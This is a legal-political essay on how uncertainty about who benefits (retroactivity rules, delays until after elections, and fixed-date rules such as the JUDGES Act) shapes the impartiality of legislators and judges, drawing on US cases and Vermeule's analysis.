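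Two decisions from 2003 show that the outcome of a case can depend on how a law is classified. California had let prosecutors bring charges of child sexual abuse after the deadline had passed. According to FindLaw's *Will the Supreme Court Compound Its Ex Post Facto Error*, the charges in *Stogner v. California* concerned acts from the 1950s and 1960s, when the deadline was three years. The Court ruled by five votes to four that a legislature can't revive an expired prosecution. The veil rationale supports this result because a legislature with that power could look through old accusations and decide which to reopen. Lack of warning is a weaker reason, since anyone who abused a child in 1960 knew that it was a crime.

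In *Smith v. Doe*, the Court let Alaska apply its sex offender registry to people who had committed their crimes before the registry existed. The vote was 6–3, as the Heritage Foundation's *Ex Post Facto* notes. The majority treated registration as civil, partly because Alaska had adopted "distinctly civil procedures". But the state's legislators could have found these offenders' names in court records, so they could identify the people the law would affect at least as easily as the legislators in *Stogner* could.

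### Ellingburg's restitution and the meaning of "crime"

Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank before April 1996, when Congress passed an act that required people convicted of certain crimes to compensate their victims. A court sentenced him later that year and ordered him to pay $7,567.25 in restitution. Ellingburg eventually argued that the order violated the ban on ex post facto laws, but a federal appeals court held that this kind of restitution wasn't criminal punishment.

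The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on January 20, 2026. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relied on the text and structure of the act, which calls restitution a "penalty" and allows courts to order it only after a conviction. The defendant's opponent at sentencing is the government, not the victim, and a defendant who doesn't pay can go to prison. Congress also wanted to compensate victims, but its intent to punish was enough to make restitution a punishment. Kavanaugh distinguished *Smith v. Doe* because Alaska had used civil procedures. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which could still consider other arguments for making Ellingburg pay.

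The government had agreed with Ellingburg that restitution was punishment, so the Court had to appoint a lawyer to argue the other side. In *Justices hold that restitution requirements imposed on federal convicts can't be ratcheted*, Mann (2026) says the result was so obvious that the opinion broke no new ground.

Thomas, in an opinion that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, would go further. He counts twelve factors in the Court's tests for criminal punishment and objects that legislators control several of them. Under those tests, legislators might be able to fine people $10,000 for coffee they had already drunk, as long as they called the fine civil, put it in the civil code and had a health agency collect it. Thomas would return to what he thinks "crime" meant in 1798, a wrong against the whole community that the government pursues on its own behalf. The ban would then also cover civil fines,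 agency penalties and speeding tickets.

This proposal fits the veil rationale better than the current tests do, because legislators who can see whom a law will hurt can also choose whatever label lets them pass it. But Thomas would still leave out disputes between private parties, so Connecticut could again reopen the Calders' inheritance case.

Thomas has also questioned whether *Calder* was right to exclude civil laws, and historians disagree. Zoldan, in *The Civil Ex Post Facto Clause*, argues that the Court got its history wrong. In the Georgetown Law bibliography, John Mikhail agrees and doubts that James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention are reliable. Robert Natelson thinks *Calder* was correct, and Caleb Nelson thinks the phrase was ambiguous until later decisions settled its meaning. According to *Retroactivity of Legislation*, John Dickinson had warned the delegates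 at the Convention that Blackstone used "ex post facto" only for criminal law.

In another case from 1798, Iredell gave a practical reason for the limit, which was that there was little reason to fear legislatures would unjustly transfer property from one person to another. This was surprisingly trusting, because American states had recently confiscated the property of named people.

### Retroactive civil laws

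Vermeule doesn't find it very puzzling that retroactive criminal and civil laws are treated differently. Criminal laws usually do more harm and carry more stigma, so impartiality matters more for them. He thinks legislatures gain enough information and flexibility from passing civil laws retroactively to make up for the loss of impartiality. Other rules also restrain some retroactive civil laws.

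If a statute "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", US courts presume that Congress didn't intend it to apply to those events unless it said so clearly. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment, and while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims of such discrimination to claim damages for the first time. The Court refused to apply the change to her case. The presumption makes it harder for Congress to burden people retroactively by accident or in secret, but it doesn't stop a majority that is willing to do so openly.

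The Court gives Congress even more freedom over taxes. In 1986 Congress created an estate tax deduction to encourage sales of company shares to employees. Jerry Carlton, the executor of a woman's estate, bought shares and sold them to an employee plan two days later at a loss, because the deduction was worth much more than the loss. A year later, Congress retroactively limited the deduction to shares the deceased had owned before death. The Court upheld the change in *United States v. Carlton* (1994) because Congress had acted promptly to correct what it reasonably saw as a mistake. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed but thought that reaching back further than the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions.

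*Carlton* shows a drawback of prospectivity. Advance notice lets a rival politician change his behavior to avoid punishment under a new criminal law, but it also lets taxpayers change theirs to avoid a new tax. If Congress had announced that the deduction would end in six months, other estates could have rushed to use it.

*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) marks an outer limit on retroactive laws. A 1992 act required a company that had left coal mining in the 1960s to help pay for retired miners' health care. Five justices thought this was unconstitutional, four because it took property without compensation and the fifth because it violated due process.

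### Whether known losers can protect themselves

According to Vermeule, the law professor Saul Levmore argues in *The Case for Retroactive Taxation* (1993) that a legislature is less likely to pass a rule that burdens an identifiable group than one whose victims nobody can identify, because known losers can organize to stop it. This challenges the assumption that it is dangerous for a law's losers to be identifiable.

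The uncertainty that restrains legislators might also discourage a law's future victims from resisting it. Suppose a bad law would cost each of 50 firms $1 million. If the law is retroactive, those firms know who they are, and each has a reason to spend up to $1 million to defeat it. If it is prospective and will hit 50 out of 5,000 firms at random, each firm faces an average loss of only $10,000. The total at stake is still $50 million, but if a lobbyist costs $20,000, no firm will hire one unless several can share the cost.

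Vermeule uses this point against Krent, because it suggests that identifiable targets may not need a constitutional ban. But Levmore's and Krent's arguments are compatible. Krent claims that criminals can't defend themselves politically but the usual targets of civil laws can. If he is right, Levmore's argument applies to companies and taxpayers but not to prisoners, which supports a strict rule for criminal punishment and a looser one for civil laws.

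Lobbying may not be an adequate defense, even for the rich. The people who would gain from a retroactive law often know who they are too, and they will lobby for it. Legislators may also threaten a company with a retroactive burden and then accept campaign contributions to drop the idea. Doran lists this risk among the traditional arguments for protecting people from losses when the law changes.

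Public anger can also outweigh money. In March 2009, the House of Representatives passed a 90 percent tax on bonuses at financial firms that had received more than $5 billion in bailout money. The Tax Foundation, which opposed the bill, called it a precedent for "retroactive punishments on unpopular groups". The House passed it even though bankers were easy to identify and had plenty of money for lobbyists. The bill never became law, so the episode also partly supports Levmore.

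### Choosing presidents before anyone knows the candidates

The Constitution lets Congress decide by law who becomes president if the president and vice president both die or can't serve. Vermeule counts this as a veil rule only if Congress must make the decision in advance. After a president's death, legislators could write a clear succession law, but they would know the possible successors and could choose one from their own party.

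Lawmakers can still know who will benefit from a prospective rule. In 1947, when Harry Truman had no vice president, a Republican Congress put the Speaker of the House, a Republican, next in line after the vice president. The law was prospective, since Truman was alive, but everyone knew which party would gain the presidency if he died before the next election. Truman had proposed a similar change in 1945, when the Speaker was a Democrat, so the idea wasn't simply a Republican trick. Still, if the law had taken effect only after the next election, Congress would have known less about which party it would help.

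Rules for counting electoral votes raise the same problem. After the disputed election of 1876, Congress had to invent a procedure when it already knew the candidates and the disputed states. It created a 15-member commission, and the two parties could agree to it because they were uncertain how it would decide. Democrats agreed partly because they expected the deciding member to be an independent justice, David Davis. Davis dropped out after the Illinois legislature elected him to the Senate. A Republican justice replaced him, which removed the uncertainty, and the commission gave every disputed vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, by 8 to 7.

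Congress later wrote permanent rules in the Electoral Count Act of 1887. Senator John Sherman pointed out in the 1886 debate that it was early in a presidential term, when "no party advantage can be derived from our decision." Nobody could know then which votes would be in dispute in 1888. But the act was badly drafted, and unclear rules let people choose an interpretation after they know the result. In January 2021, President Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes for Joe Biden during the count.

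Congress replaced much of the old act with the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022, almost two years before the next presidential election. The new act requires states to appoint their electors under laws passed before election day, so a state legislature can't change the method once it has seen the votes. It also requires a fifth of each chamber of Congress to support an objection to a state's votes, up from one member of each chamber under the old act.

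Legislators had fairly little idea whom these rules would help when they chose them, because few could predict which states would be close in 2024. They could tell much more easily whom the provision limiting the vice president to a ceremonial role in the count would affect. Everyone knew that Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would normally preside at the next count. Republicans therefore had an interest in limiting her power, while Democrats were giving up a possible advantage. Many Democrats had just argued that Pence had no power beyond a ceremonial role, and keeping that position probably mattered more to them than any use Harris might have made of such power.

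### Old rules and later interpretations

Even if lawmakers don't know who will benefit from a rule, the judges who later interpret it usually know who will benefit from their reading, so the result can still be partisan. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court held that due process prevents courts from applying an unforeseeable expansion of a criminal law to past conduct. But Krent finds that courts have rarely enforced this limit and have accepted some surprising readings as foreseeable. A Montana court, for instance, held that a tennis shoe could be a weapon.

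Elections make the problem worse because a single interpretation may decide who holds power. FindLaw's *Mark Foley's Name Is on the Ballot* suggests that this worry may have influenced the Supreme Court in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), and reads the ruling as implying that judges should stay close to the text of rules enacted before the vote. But the justices also knew which candidate their decision would help. Vermeule points out that they limited their reasoning to the circumstances of that election, so they had little need to worry about how it might affect their preferred candidates in future elections.

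In Alaska's 2010 Senate race, Senator Lisa Murkowski lost the Republican primary to Joe Miller and ran in the general election as a write-in candidate, so voters had to write her name on the ballot. Alaska law required officials to count a write-in vote if the voter filled in an oval and wrote either the candidate's last name or the name as it appeared on the declaration of candidacy. The law made these rules mandatory and allowed no exceptions. Officials accepted misspellings of "Murkowski" when they could tell whom the voter meant, and Miller sued.

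The Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the officials in December. It held that minor misspellings didn't matter if the voter's intention was clear. But it refused to count votes where the voter had left the oval blank, according to Ballot Access News' *Alaska Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court, Says Write-ins May be Misspelled*. Murkowski led by more than 10,000 votes, and by 2,169 without the ballots Miller's campaign had challenged, as Salon (2010) reported. The spelling rule therefore didn't decide the winner, though the judges knew which candidate it would help.

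In *Election Law Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Flanders (2012) argues that courts should give special respect to election rules written when neither party could know whom they would favor. His examples include Alaska's spelling rule and the residency rule that opponents used to challenge Rahm Emanuel's candidacy for mayor of Chicago. Courts often interpret unclear election laws to let more people vote and give them more choice. Flanders replies that the legislature's earlier decision was democratic too, and that a neutral rule may deserve to stand even if some voters lose out.

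His argument is weaker if the court's approach was also older than the dispute. In *Senate Bill 31*, the Alaska state senator Joe Thomas (2011) collected decisions showing that it was. In 1978 the court required "clear and unmistakable" language before it would read a statute as taking away someone's vote, and it emphasized voters' intentions in several later cases. State of Elections (2009) reports that a trial judge also accepted five disputed write-in ballots in a 2009 race that the write-in candidate won by three votes. None of these judges could have known that their approach would help Murkowski. The court therefore seems to have applied an old principle to an unclear statute rather than invented a new one for her.

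The spelling rule may also have been less neutral than Flanders thinks. Legislators couldn't know whether it would hurt Republicans or Democrats, but most of them could expect to run as party nominees with their names printed on the ballot. A strict spelling rule mainly threatens outsiders, especially those with difficult names.

The federal judge who dismissed Miller's later challenge called the law "a poorly drafted state statute" and urged the legislature to clarify it. Senator Thomas's bill would have required officials to count a write-in vote despite minor spelling variations if they could tell what the voter intended. He introduced it in early 2011, when nobody knew which party's candidate would next need write-in votes.

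## Delay until after an election: legislators' pay and new offices

Prospectivity alone does little to stop legislators from raising their own pay. A raise that starts next month is prospective, but the members who vote for it know who will collect it. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment adds a delay by barring any law "varying the compensation" of senators and representatives from taking effect "until an election of Representatives shall have intervened".

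### Two centuries to ratify

James Madison proposed the amendment in 1789, after the ratifying conventions of Virginia, New York and North Carolina had asked for one like it. He thought legislators were unlikely to abuse their power over their own pay, but he saw "a seeming indecorum" in their having it. Only six states ratified the amendment along with the Bill of Rights, too few to bring it into force.

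Two pay raises gave people reasons to remember Madison's proposed amendment, which would delay any change in congressional pay until after a House election. In 1816 Congress replaced its daily pay of $6 with a salary of $1,500 a year. Voters were furious, more than half of the House did not return, and Congress soon repealed the law. In 1873 Congress raised its pay from $5,000 to $7,500 and backdated the raise by two years. Newspapers called this the Salary Grab. Ohio ratified Madison's amendment in protest, and by 1874 the salary was back at $5,000, according to Annenberg Classroom.

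The amendment had no deadline, and Gregory Watson, a University of Texas student, argued in a class paper that states could still ratify it. He received a low grade and started a national campaign. The National Taxpayers Union's *Taxpayers on the Hook for Congressional Back Pay Lawsuit* notes that congressional salaries rose from about $70,000 to $125,000 between 1982 and 1991, which helped his campaign. In May 1992, Michigan became the 38th state to ratify the amendment, and it took effect.

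### What delay adds to the fear of voters

Vermeule finds the amendment puzzling on closer inspection because the Constitution already requires Congress to publish its proceedings and spending, so voters can see a pay raise and punish the members who passed it. Someone designing a constitution should worry more about hidden self-dealing, such as kickbacks. The scandals of 1816 and 1873 support his argument, since voters forced Congress to back down both times without the amendment.

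His answer is that delay makes a member unsure whether she will receive the raise she votes for. If she loses the next election, the money will go to her successor, who may be a political rival. Without the delay, a member who expects to lose has the strongest reason to take the money now. Congress passed the Salary Grab, for example, on the last day of its term, when voters could no longer remove the members who had already lost their seats or decided to retire. Those members collected about $5,000 each in back pay, which the amendment would have prevented.

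Suppose Congress votes itself a raise of $10,000 a year. If the raise starts immediately, at the beginning of a two-year term, every House member gets an extra $20,000 by the end of the term. If it starts after the next election, its expected value over the following term is $19,000 for a member with a 95 percent chance of re-election and $10,000 for one with a 50 percent chance.

Members can also keep a raise for many terms. If a member has the same chance p of winning each election and runs until she loses, she can expect to serve 1/(1 − p) terms, counting the current one. An immediate raise is then worth $20,000/(1 − p) to her, and a delayed one is worth p times as much. Delay lowers the value from $400,000 to $380,000 for the safe member and from $40,000 to $20,000 for the vulnerable one.

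Delay creates little uncertainty for most House members, because they usually win re-election. More than 95 percent of those who sought re-election in 2024 won, and about 85 percent did even in 2010, a bad year for incumbents. With an 85 percent chance of re-election, the delayed raise is still worth an average of $17,000 over the next term. Delay creates even less uncertainty in the Senate, because only about a third of senators are up for election in each House election. A senator with four years left knows she will collect the raise. Vermeule points out that Madison got this wrong when he told the House that pay would not change until there was "a change in the Legislature". Waiting until every senator had faced re-election would take three elections, which Vermeule thinks would delay ordinary salary adjustments too long for little extra impartiality.

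### Veil, conflict-of-interest rule or electoral check

Even a 50 percent chance of re-election doesn't put a member behind much of a veil of ignorance. In the model of a selfish official, uncertainty produces impartial decisions because she might end up among the people the law harms. But a member who loses her seat pays only a tiny share of her successor's raise, as a taxpayer. Delay reduces her expected gain, but if she cares only about money, she will still vote for the raise unless she has almost no chance of re-election. Vermeule's point about rivals adds a possible deterrent, since she may hate the idea of paying the person who beat her, but this probably matters little to someone who expects to win.

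The amendment also resembles a conflict-of-interest rule, which makes a decision-maker certain that she won't benefit. Members can't receive the raise during the current term, and those who are retiring won't receive it at all. Vermeule notes that a rule fully matching Madison's stated purpose would have barred members who voted for a raise from serving in the next Congress, or denied them the extra pay. The amendment does neither, so it is a weak conflict-of-interest rule for members who stay in Congress.

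The delay makes more sense as an aid to voters. Suppose voting for the raise lowers a member's chance of re-election, and she compares the extra money with the $348,000 she would earn over another term at the current salary of $174,000. The table shows the largest drop in that chance she would accept, counting pay only until the end of the next term and ignoring what she could earn elsewhere.

| Chance of re-election before the vote | Largest drop accepted for an immediate raise | Largest drop accepted for a delayed raise |
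|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 50 percent | 8.2 points | 2.7 points |

The delay roughly halves the electoral risk that the safe member will take and cuts the vulnerable member's by two-thirds. Less voter anger is needed to stop the safe member because she can no longer take the money before voters respond, but the delay still depends on voters being angry. If nobody notices the raise, or if both parties agree not to mention it during the campaign, a safe member loses very little beyond having to wait for the money.

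The wait can also be short. Congress could pass a raise in October of an election year, when members have seen polls of their own races, and collect it in January.

### Rises that happen without a vote

The Ethics Reform Act of 1989 was supposed to remove politics from decisions about congressional pay. It stopped members from accepting fees for speeches, which had brought some of them tens of thousands of dollars a year, and in return gave them an automatic cost-of-living adjustment. The adjustment equals the change in a national index of wages and benefits minus half a percentage point, up to 5 percent a year.

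John Boehner, a Republican congressman who later became Speaker of the House, challenged the adjustments soon after the amendment took effect. His fellow plaintiffs included 27 other members and 108 defeated candidates. They argued that members were getting annual raises without an annual vote or an election in between. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), rejected the claim. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 5* (2023) explains that the court considered the 1989 act the only relevant law and treated each later adjustment as that act in operation. The act did not change anyone's pay until after the 1990 election.

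Another congressman, Bob Schaffer, brought a similar case a few years later. An appeals court dismissed it in 2001 because a pay increase doesn't harm a member of Congress, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Members Of Congress Are Not Harmed By Pay Increases*.

*Boehner* is a reasonable reading of the text, and members in 1989 decided under a fair amount of uncertainty, since few could know whether they would still be in Congress decades later. But every later Congress has had to decide whether to block the next adjustment. If it does nothing, members get more money within months, with no election in between. The amendment doesn't cover that decision, even though that decision determines what members earn.

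Congress rejected the adjustment to its members' pay 21 times between 1993 and 2024, and that pay has been $174,000 since 2009. Other federal civilian employees received twelve raises in the same period, totaling 27.8 percent. Kane reports in *Congress could get a healthy pay raise, courtesy of the courts* that many members privately think they deserve more but are too afraid of their voters to accept it. These refusals are the best evidence that the electoral check matters more than the delay, since fear of voters has restrained members for years on a decision that the delay doesn't cover. The check may even be too strong, as veteran lawmakers complain that stagnant pay drives younger members out.

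### The lawsuit over frozen pay

In 2024 a bipartisan group of current and former members of Congress sued for pay adjustments that Congress had blocked. They argued that each law blocking an adjustment changed their pay without an intervening election. Judge Eric Bruggink (2024), in *Davis v. United States*, observed that the problem was "of Congress' own making" and that nearly all the plaintiffs had voted for some of the freezes. He still let the salary claim proceed, but only for adjustments from March 2018 onward.

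The government argued that a freeze doesn't vary pay, because members earn the same before and after it. Bruggink disagreed in May 2026, holding that the amendment covers cuts as well as raises and that blocking a raise already promised by law counts as a change, according to Roll Call's *Judge weighs in on lawmaker cost-of-living case* (2026). The Federal Circuit's *Beer v. United States* (2012) had already treated the same 1989 act as a firm promise to judges, whose pay the Constitution forbids Congress to reduce. Judges are more sympathetic plaintiffs, however, because they had no vote on the laws that broke that promise.

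The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the suit, estimates that it could cost $69 million. It also argues that Madison wanted to stop legislators from enriching themselves, and that freezing one's own pay does the opposite. That describes Madison's purpose well, but "varying" naturally covers a change in either direction. Cuts also carry a risk. In the House debate of 1789, Theodore Sedgwick warned that restricting pay would leave only wealthy people able to serve. A rich majority could use a sudden cut to push out poorer colleagues, and a delay would at least give those colleagues time to object.

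Delay changes a legislator's incentives differently when she votes for a pay cut. She gets credit with voters immediately, but the cut takes effect after the election and may fall on her successor. If she is retiring, she can vote for a large cut without losing any pay herself.

Bruggink has not yet decided when an election "intervenes". The plaintiffs argue that Congress passed some freezes after early voting had begun in certain states. The early voting matters a great deal if the amendment is meant to let voters respond to the law, because people who have already voted can't. It shouldn't matter much if the amendment is meant to keep members from knowing who will benefit, since they don't know who has won until officials count the votes. Bruggink expects higher courts to make the final decision.

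### Withholding pay during a shutdown

Voters are often annoyed that members of Congress keep getting paid during a government shutdown while other federal workers go unpaid. In 2013 Congress passed the No Budget, No Pay Act, which would have withheld the salaries of members of either chamber until that chamber adopted a budget. To comply with the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, the act would have released the money on the last day of that Congress even if the chamber had not adopted one. Both chambers adopted budgets in time, so no court tested the act. Members again proposed stopping or postponing their own pay during the funding disputes of 2025 and 2026.

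If Bruggink is right that the amendment covers cuts, a law that permanently withholds members' pay can't take effect until after the next House election. A law that only postpones payment has a better chance of being upheld, because members eventually receive their full salary. Its supporters can also cite *Massie v. Pelosi*, in which a federal district judge let the House deduct fines from the salaries of members who refused to wear masks during the pandemic. The judge reasoned that the fines did not change the members' official annual salaries.

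Delaying a forfeiture law until after an election would make it useless in the current shutdown but probably fairer. During a shutdown, each party knows which side is holding out and can guess which side has more members who need their paychecks. A member who votes on a penalty for the next Congress doesn't know which party will be in the majority or whether she'll want to block a budget herself. She is much closer to a veil of ignorance than the amendment puts her when she votes on an ordinary raise, because she could easily end up on the losing side.

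### State raises after the votes are in

Many state constitutions forbid legislators to change their pay during their current term. Unlike the federal rule, this lets legislators who have just been re-elected vote for a raise that takes effect when their new term starts. New York's legislature did this in December 2022, when it met in special session and raised its members' salaries from $110,000 to $142,000, effective January 1.

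By then legislators knew whether they had been re-elected, and so whether they would get the raise. For re-elected members, p was almost 1, and they would not face voters again for nearly two years. The federal amendment would have made them wait until after the 2024 election, because it requires an election after the law passes, not just a new term. A state could prevent this by copying the amendment's wording.

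### New offices for the legislators who create them

The Ineligibility Clause, in Article I, section 6 of the original Constitution, is another delay rule for members of Congress. A member can't be appointed to a federal civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it "encreased", during the term for which she was elected. Vermeule calls this the Emoluments Clause, a name more often used for the Constitution's limits on gifts and payments to officials.

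A senator might support a bill to create an agency because the president has promised her the well-paid job of running it. A separate rule makes her give up her seat before taking the job, but that won't deter her if she prefers the job. Justice Joseph Story thought the Ineligibility Clause would remove "improper bias" from such votes.

At the Convention of 1787, an early proposal would have barred legislators from every federal office during their terms and for up to a year afterward. Some delegates feared that this would discourage talented and ambitious people from running for Congress. Madison proposed what he called a "middle ground", which covered only offices that had been newly created or had their pay raised. The final clause applies only until the end of the term for which the legislator was elected. A permanent ban on taking those offices would have separated legislators' votes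 from their own ambitions more completely, though they could still have created jobs for their friends.

Vermeule argues that the weaker rule is still useful because it makes the president's promise less reliable. If the member loses the next election, the president may no longer need to keep her or anyone else in Congress happy, and could offer the job to someone whose vote still matters. The president may also lose office before the job becomes available. If the job needs Senate approval, a new Senate may refuse to confirm her.

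How much uncertainty this creates depends on when in her term a legislator votes. A senator who votes for a new agency in the first month of her six-year term has to wait almost six years to run it. A House member who votes for it in December after an election has to wait only a few weeks, and she already knows who will be president and who will control the Senate. The clause also doesn't cover existing offices unless their pay has gone up, so a president can promise a legislator an existing ambassadorship in return for her vote and give it to her the next day.

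### Cutting the salary back

The clause has become a nuisance to presidents, because the pay of senior officials may rise for ordinary reasons during the term of a senator they want to appoint. Congress usually solves this by lowering the salary to what it was when the senator's term began. It did this in 1909 so that Senator Philander Knox could become secretary of state, but the device is named after Senator William Saxbe. Cabinet pay had risen from $35,000 to $60,000 in 1969, during Saxbe's term, and Congress cut the attorney general's salary back to $35,000 so that he could take that job in 1974.

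Opponents of the Saxbe fix point to the text, which applies if the pay "shall have been encreased", and argue that a later cut doesn't undo the increase. The law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen made this case in a 1994 article, *Is Lloyd Bentsen Unconstitutional?*, after Senator Bentsen became treasury secretary. Supporters reply that an increase means a net increase over the term, and that a senator who takes the job at the old salary gains nothing from the raise. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with the opponents in 1987 and with the supporters in 2009. The courts haven't settled the matter, partly because it is hard to find anyone with standing to sue. A Foreign Service officer who challenged Hillary Clinton's appointment as secretary of state lost for lack of standing in 2009.

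Supporters of the fix have the better argument about the purpose of the clause, at least for salaries. The fix replaces a delay with something closer to a conflict-of-interest rule. A senator who would otherwise be unsure whether she'll ever collect the higher pay knows that she won't collect it in the job she is about to take. For Clinton, the difference was $4,700 a year, which can hardly have affected her votes.

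But the fix also gives Congress a choice that the clause was meant to deny it. Members know who wants the job when they vote on the pay cut, so they can pass it for a friend and refuse it to an enemy. A permanent law that automatically gave every former member the old salary would avoid this, though Paulsen's reading of the text would still count against it. No pay cut can solve the problem if Congress created the office during the senator's term, because the benefit she voted for was the job itself.

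## Long delays and phase-in periods

One election is a short wait for a member of Congress with a safe seat. Constitutional designers can try to make her think further ahead by requiring her decision to last for many years or by delaying its effect for many years. Requiring it to last is weaker than delaying its effect, because she still gets whatever it brings her in the first few years.

### Why durability is weaker than delay

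Nobody can predict her own interests decades ahead, so in theory someone who writes a lasting rule has no better option than to be impartial. Gouverneur Morris used a version of this argument at the Convention of 1787 when he told delegates not to fight so hard for their home states, because none of them knew in which state he or his children would be living the next year. Vermeule observes that many delegates pursued their states' short-term interests anyway and settled the major questions partly by open bargaining.

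However, people discount the future. Suppose a rule would bring a legislator 10 a year for four years, while her party is in power. For the next 26 years, she expects an 80 percent chance of losing 10 and a 20 percent chance of gaining 10, an average loss of 6 a year. Without discounting, she gains 40 and loses 156. The table shows what the gains and losses are worth to her today at two annual discount rates.

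| Discount rate | Value of early gains | Value of later costs | Her choice if the rule starts now | Her choice if a four-year delay removes the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 35 | 71 | Reject | Reject |
| 20 percent | 26 | 14 | Accept | Reject |

She switches from rejecting the rule to accepting it at a discount rate of about 12 percent. A rate of 20 percent is less extreme than it may sound, because a perfectly patient politician would act the same way if she had a one-in-six chance of leaving office each year and didn't care what happened after she left.

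Durability has even less effect when the later years are more uncertain. If the decision-maker thought she was equally likely to gain or lose 10 in each of those years, their average value would be zero, and she would accept the rule at any discount rate because of the gains in the first four years. Vermeule makes the same point when he says that a decision-maker who can see only the short term clearly should take the short-term gain.

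Delay removes the years that the legislator can predict, but it creates no new uncertainty. In the example, this works only because her early gains depend on who is in power now. If the rule instead subsidized her farm for its first four years, whenever it started, a delay would postpone the gains and the costs together. At 20 percent, the gains would be worth about 12 and the costs about 7, so she would still accept.

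Vermeule finds that precedent is the main form of durability within the Constitution. Judges who uphold a left-wing protester's right to speak may have to uphold a right-wing protester's right later, which gives them a reason to choose a fair rule. But later judges can overrule the decision or read it narrowly. They need some freedom to do this because they know more about how the rule has worked, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are honestly correcting the rule or just avoiding a result they dislike.

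The legal scholar Neal Katyal made a similar claim about impeachment. He argued that if Congress followed its own precedents, Republicans judging a Democratic president in 1998 would moderate their reading of the Constitution, because Democrats could later use that reading against a Republican president. Vermeule replies that Republicans could expect Democrats to explain away any inconvenient precedent, so restraint would be "unilateral disarmament". Most senators voted with their party in all three presidential impeachment trials since then, which suggests that Vermeule was right to be skeptical.

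Durability works better when people switch roles quickly. A trader who buys one week and sells the next has a good reason to want fair contract law, even if she discounts the future steeply.

### The slave-trade clause of 1808

The original Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V protected that clause from amendment until the same year. Vermeule distinguishes the clause from a twenty-year delay rule because it set a fixed date. Congress passed its ban in 1807, when members knew who would gain and lose from it, and the ban took effect on January 1, 1808.

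Under a true delay rule, the waiting period starts when legislators make the decision. With a ten-year delay rule, the 1807 ban would have taken effect in 1817. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment also works this way. If the date is fixed instead, legislators can better predict who will benefit as it approaches.

### The JUDGES Act of 2024

The JUDGES Act (Judicial Understaffing Delays Getting Emergencies Solved) shows how much a fixed date can matter. Presidents nominate federal judges, who serve for life if the Senate confirms them, so a bill that creates judgeships benefits whichever party holds the White House. Partly for this reason, Congress had created no district judgeships since 2003 and had passed no comprehensive judgeship law since 1990, although district court filings had risen by 30 percent.

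In April 2024, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to create 63 permanent and three temporary judgeships. The temporary judgeships, all in Oklahoma, would also have gone to judges with life tenure, but each court would have left unfilled the first vacancy arising five years or more after the new judge's confirmation. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2024) set six starting dates, two years apart, each on January 21.

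| Presidential term | New judgeships in the first batch | New judgeships in the second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 14, including the 3 temporary ones | 11 | 25 |
| 2029–2033 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| 2033–2037 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the parties were equally likely to win each presidential election, and presidents filled every seat created during their terms, each party could expect to fill 33 seats. Representative Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said that because no one could tell the future, "we were all at an equal disadvantage". The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on August 1.

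House Republican leaders did not bring the bill to a vote before the November election. Once Donald Trump had won, Republicans were sure of the first 25 judgeships. If each party had an even chance of filling the other 41, Republicans could expect to fill 45.5 seats and Democrats 20.5. The House passed the bill on December 12 by 236 votes to 173. According to The Washington Times (2024), 29 Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against.

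Courthouse News Service reported that Republicans blamed the delay more on process than politics. Darrell Issa, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, apologized for spending time on something "we should have done before the elections", but argued that the courts still needed the judges. He compared Trump's getting the first turn to winning the coin toss in a football game. He also pointed out that 25 judges were a small share of 890, and that Democrats might win the Senate in two years.

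Issa also said that home-state senators could use the blue slip, a Senate custom, to force a compromise over district judges. This would have reduced the Republican advantage, because 12 of the first 25 judgeships were in states that would have two Democratic senators from January 2025. Some advantage would have remained, since a Republican president would still have chosen the nominees.

Nadler replied that Republicans had refused to take a chance on their own candidate and had broken the agreement that made the bill fair. He and other Democrats also objected to the kind of judges Trump would appoint, but they had accepted that risk when they didn't know who would win. Nadler offered to support the same bargain starting on Inauguration Day, so that a future president, not yet known, would fill the first judgeships.

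### The veto and the reasons for it

President Joe Biden vetoed the bill on December 23. In *Message to the Senate on the President's Veto of S. 4199*, Biden (2024) didn't mention the broken bargain. He said that the House had acted hastily, that Congress hadn't resolved how to allocate the judgeships, and that neither chamber had fully studied how much work semi-retired judges and magistrate judges could do. He also objected that some of the new seats would be in states whose senators had tried to keep existing seats empty.

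The Judicial Conference (2024), which makes policy for the federal courts, had answered most of this in a letter a week earlier. In its recommendations, it had taken semi-retired and magistrate judges into account and assumed that presidents would fill every existing vacancy. Only five of the 25 districts due to get judges had vacancies without nominees. In the busiest districts, civil cases were taking four or five years, up from less than 22 months two decades earlier.

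Biden's stated reasons were therefore weak, and the timing of the House vote better explains the veto. In *Senator Coons statement on JUDGES Act veto* (2024), the Office of Senator Chris Coons regretted the veto but attributed it to the House's decision to wait for the election results. Gabe Roth of the reform group Fix the Court (2024) countered that the Senate had delayed the bill longer than the House had. Even if that is true, the Senate passed the bill before anyone knew who would make the appointments.

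The law professor Steve Vladeck (2024), in *Bonus 114*, argued that the veto signaled that court reform is worth doing only for short-term partisan advantage. Judge Robert Conrad, who wrote the Judicial Conference's letter, called the veto a departure from a long pattern of giving new judgeships to sitting presidents, according to Law & Crime's *The administration failed to support the federal judiciary* (2024).

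Both criticisms have some merit, since the veto left overloaded courts without help and presidents not yet known would still have filled 41 of the 66 judgeships. But signing the bill would have shown future majorities that they could agree to a fair gamble, wait for the result, and then pass the bill if they had won. The House vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Newsday, 2024), so the bill died.

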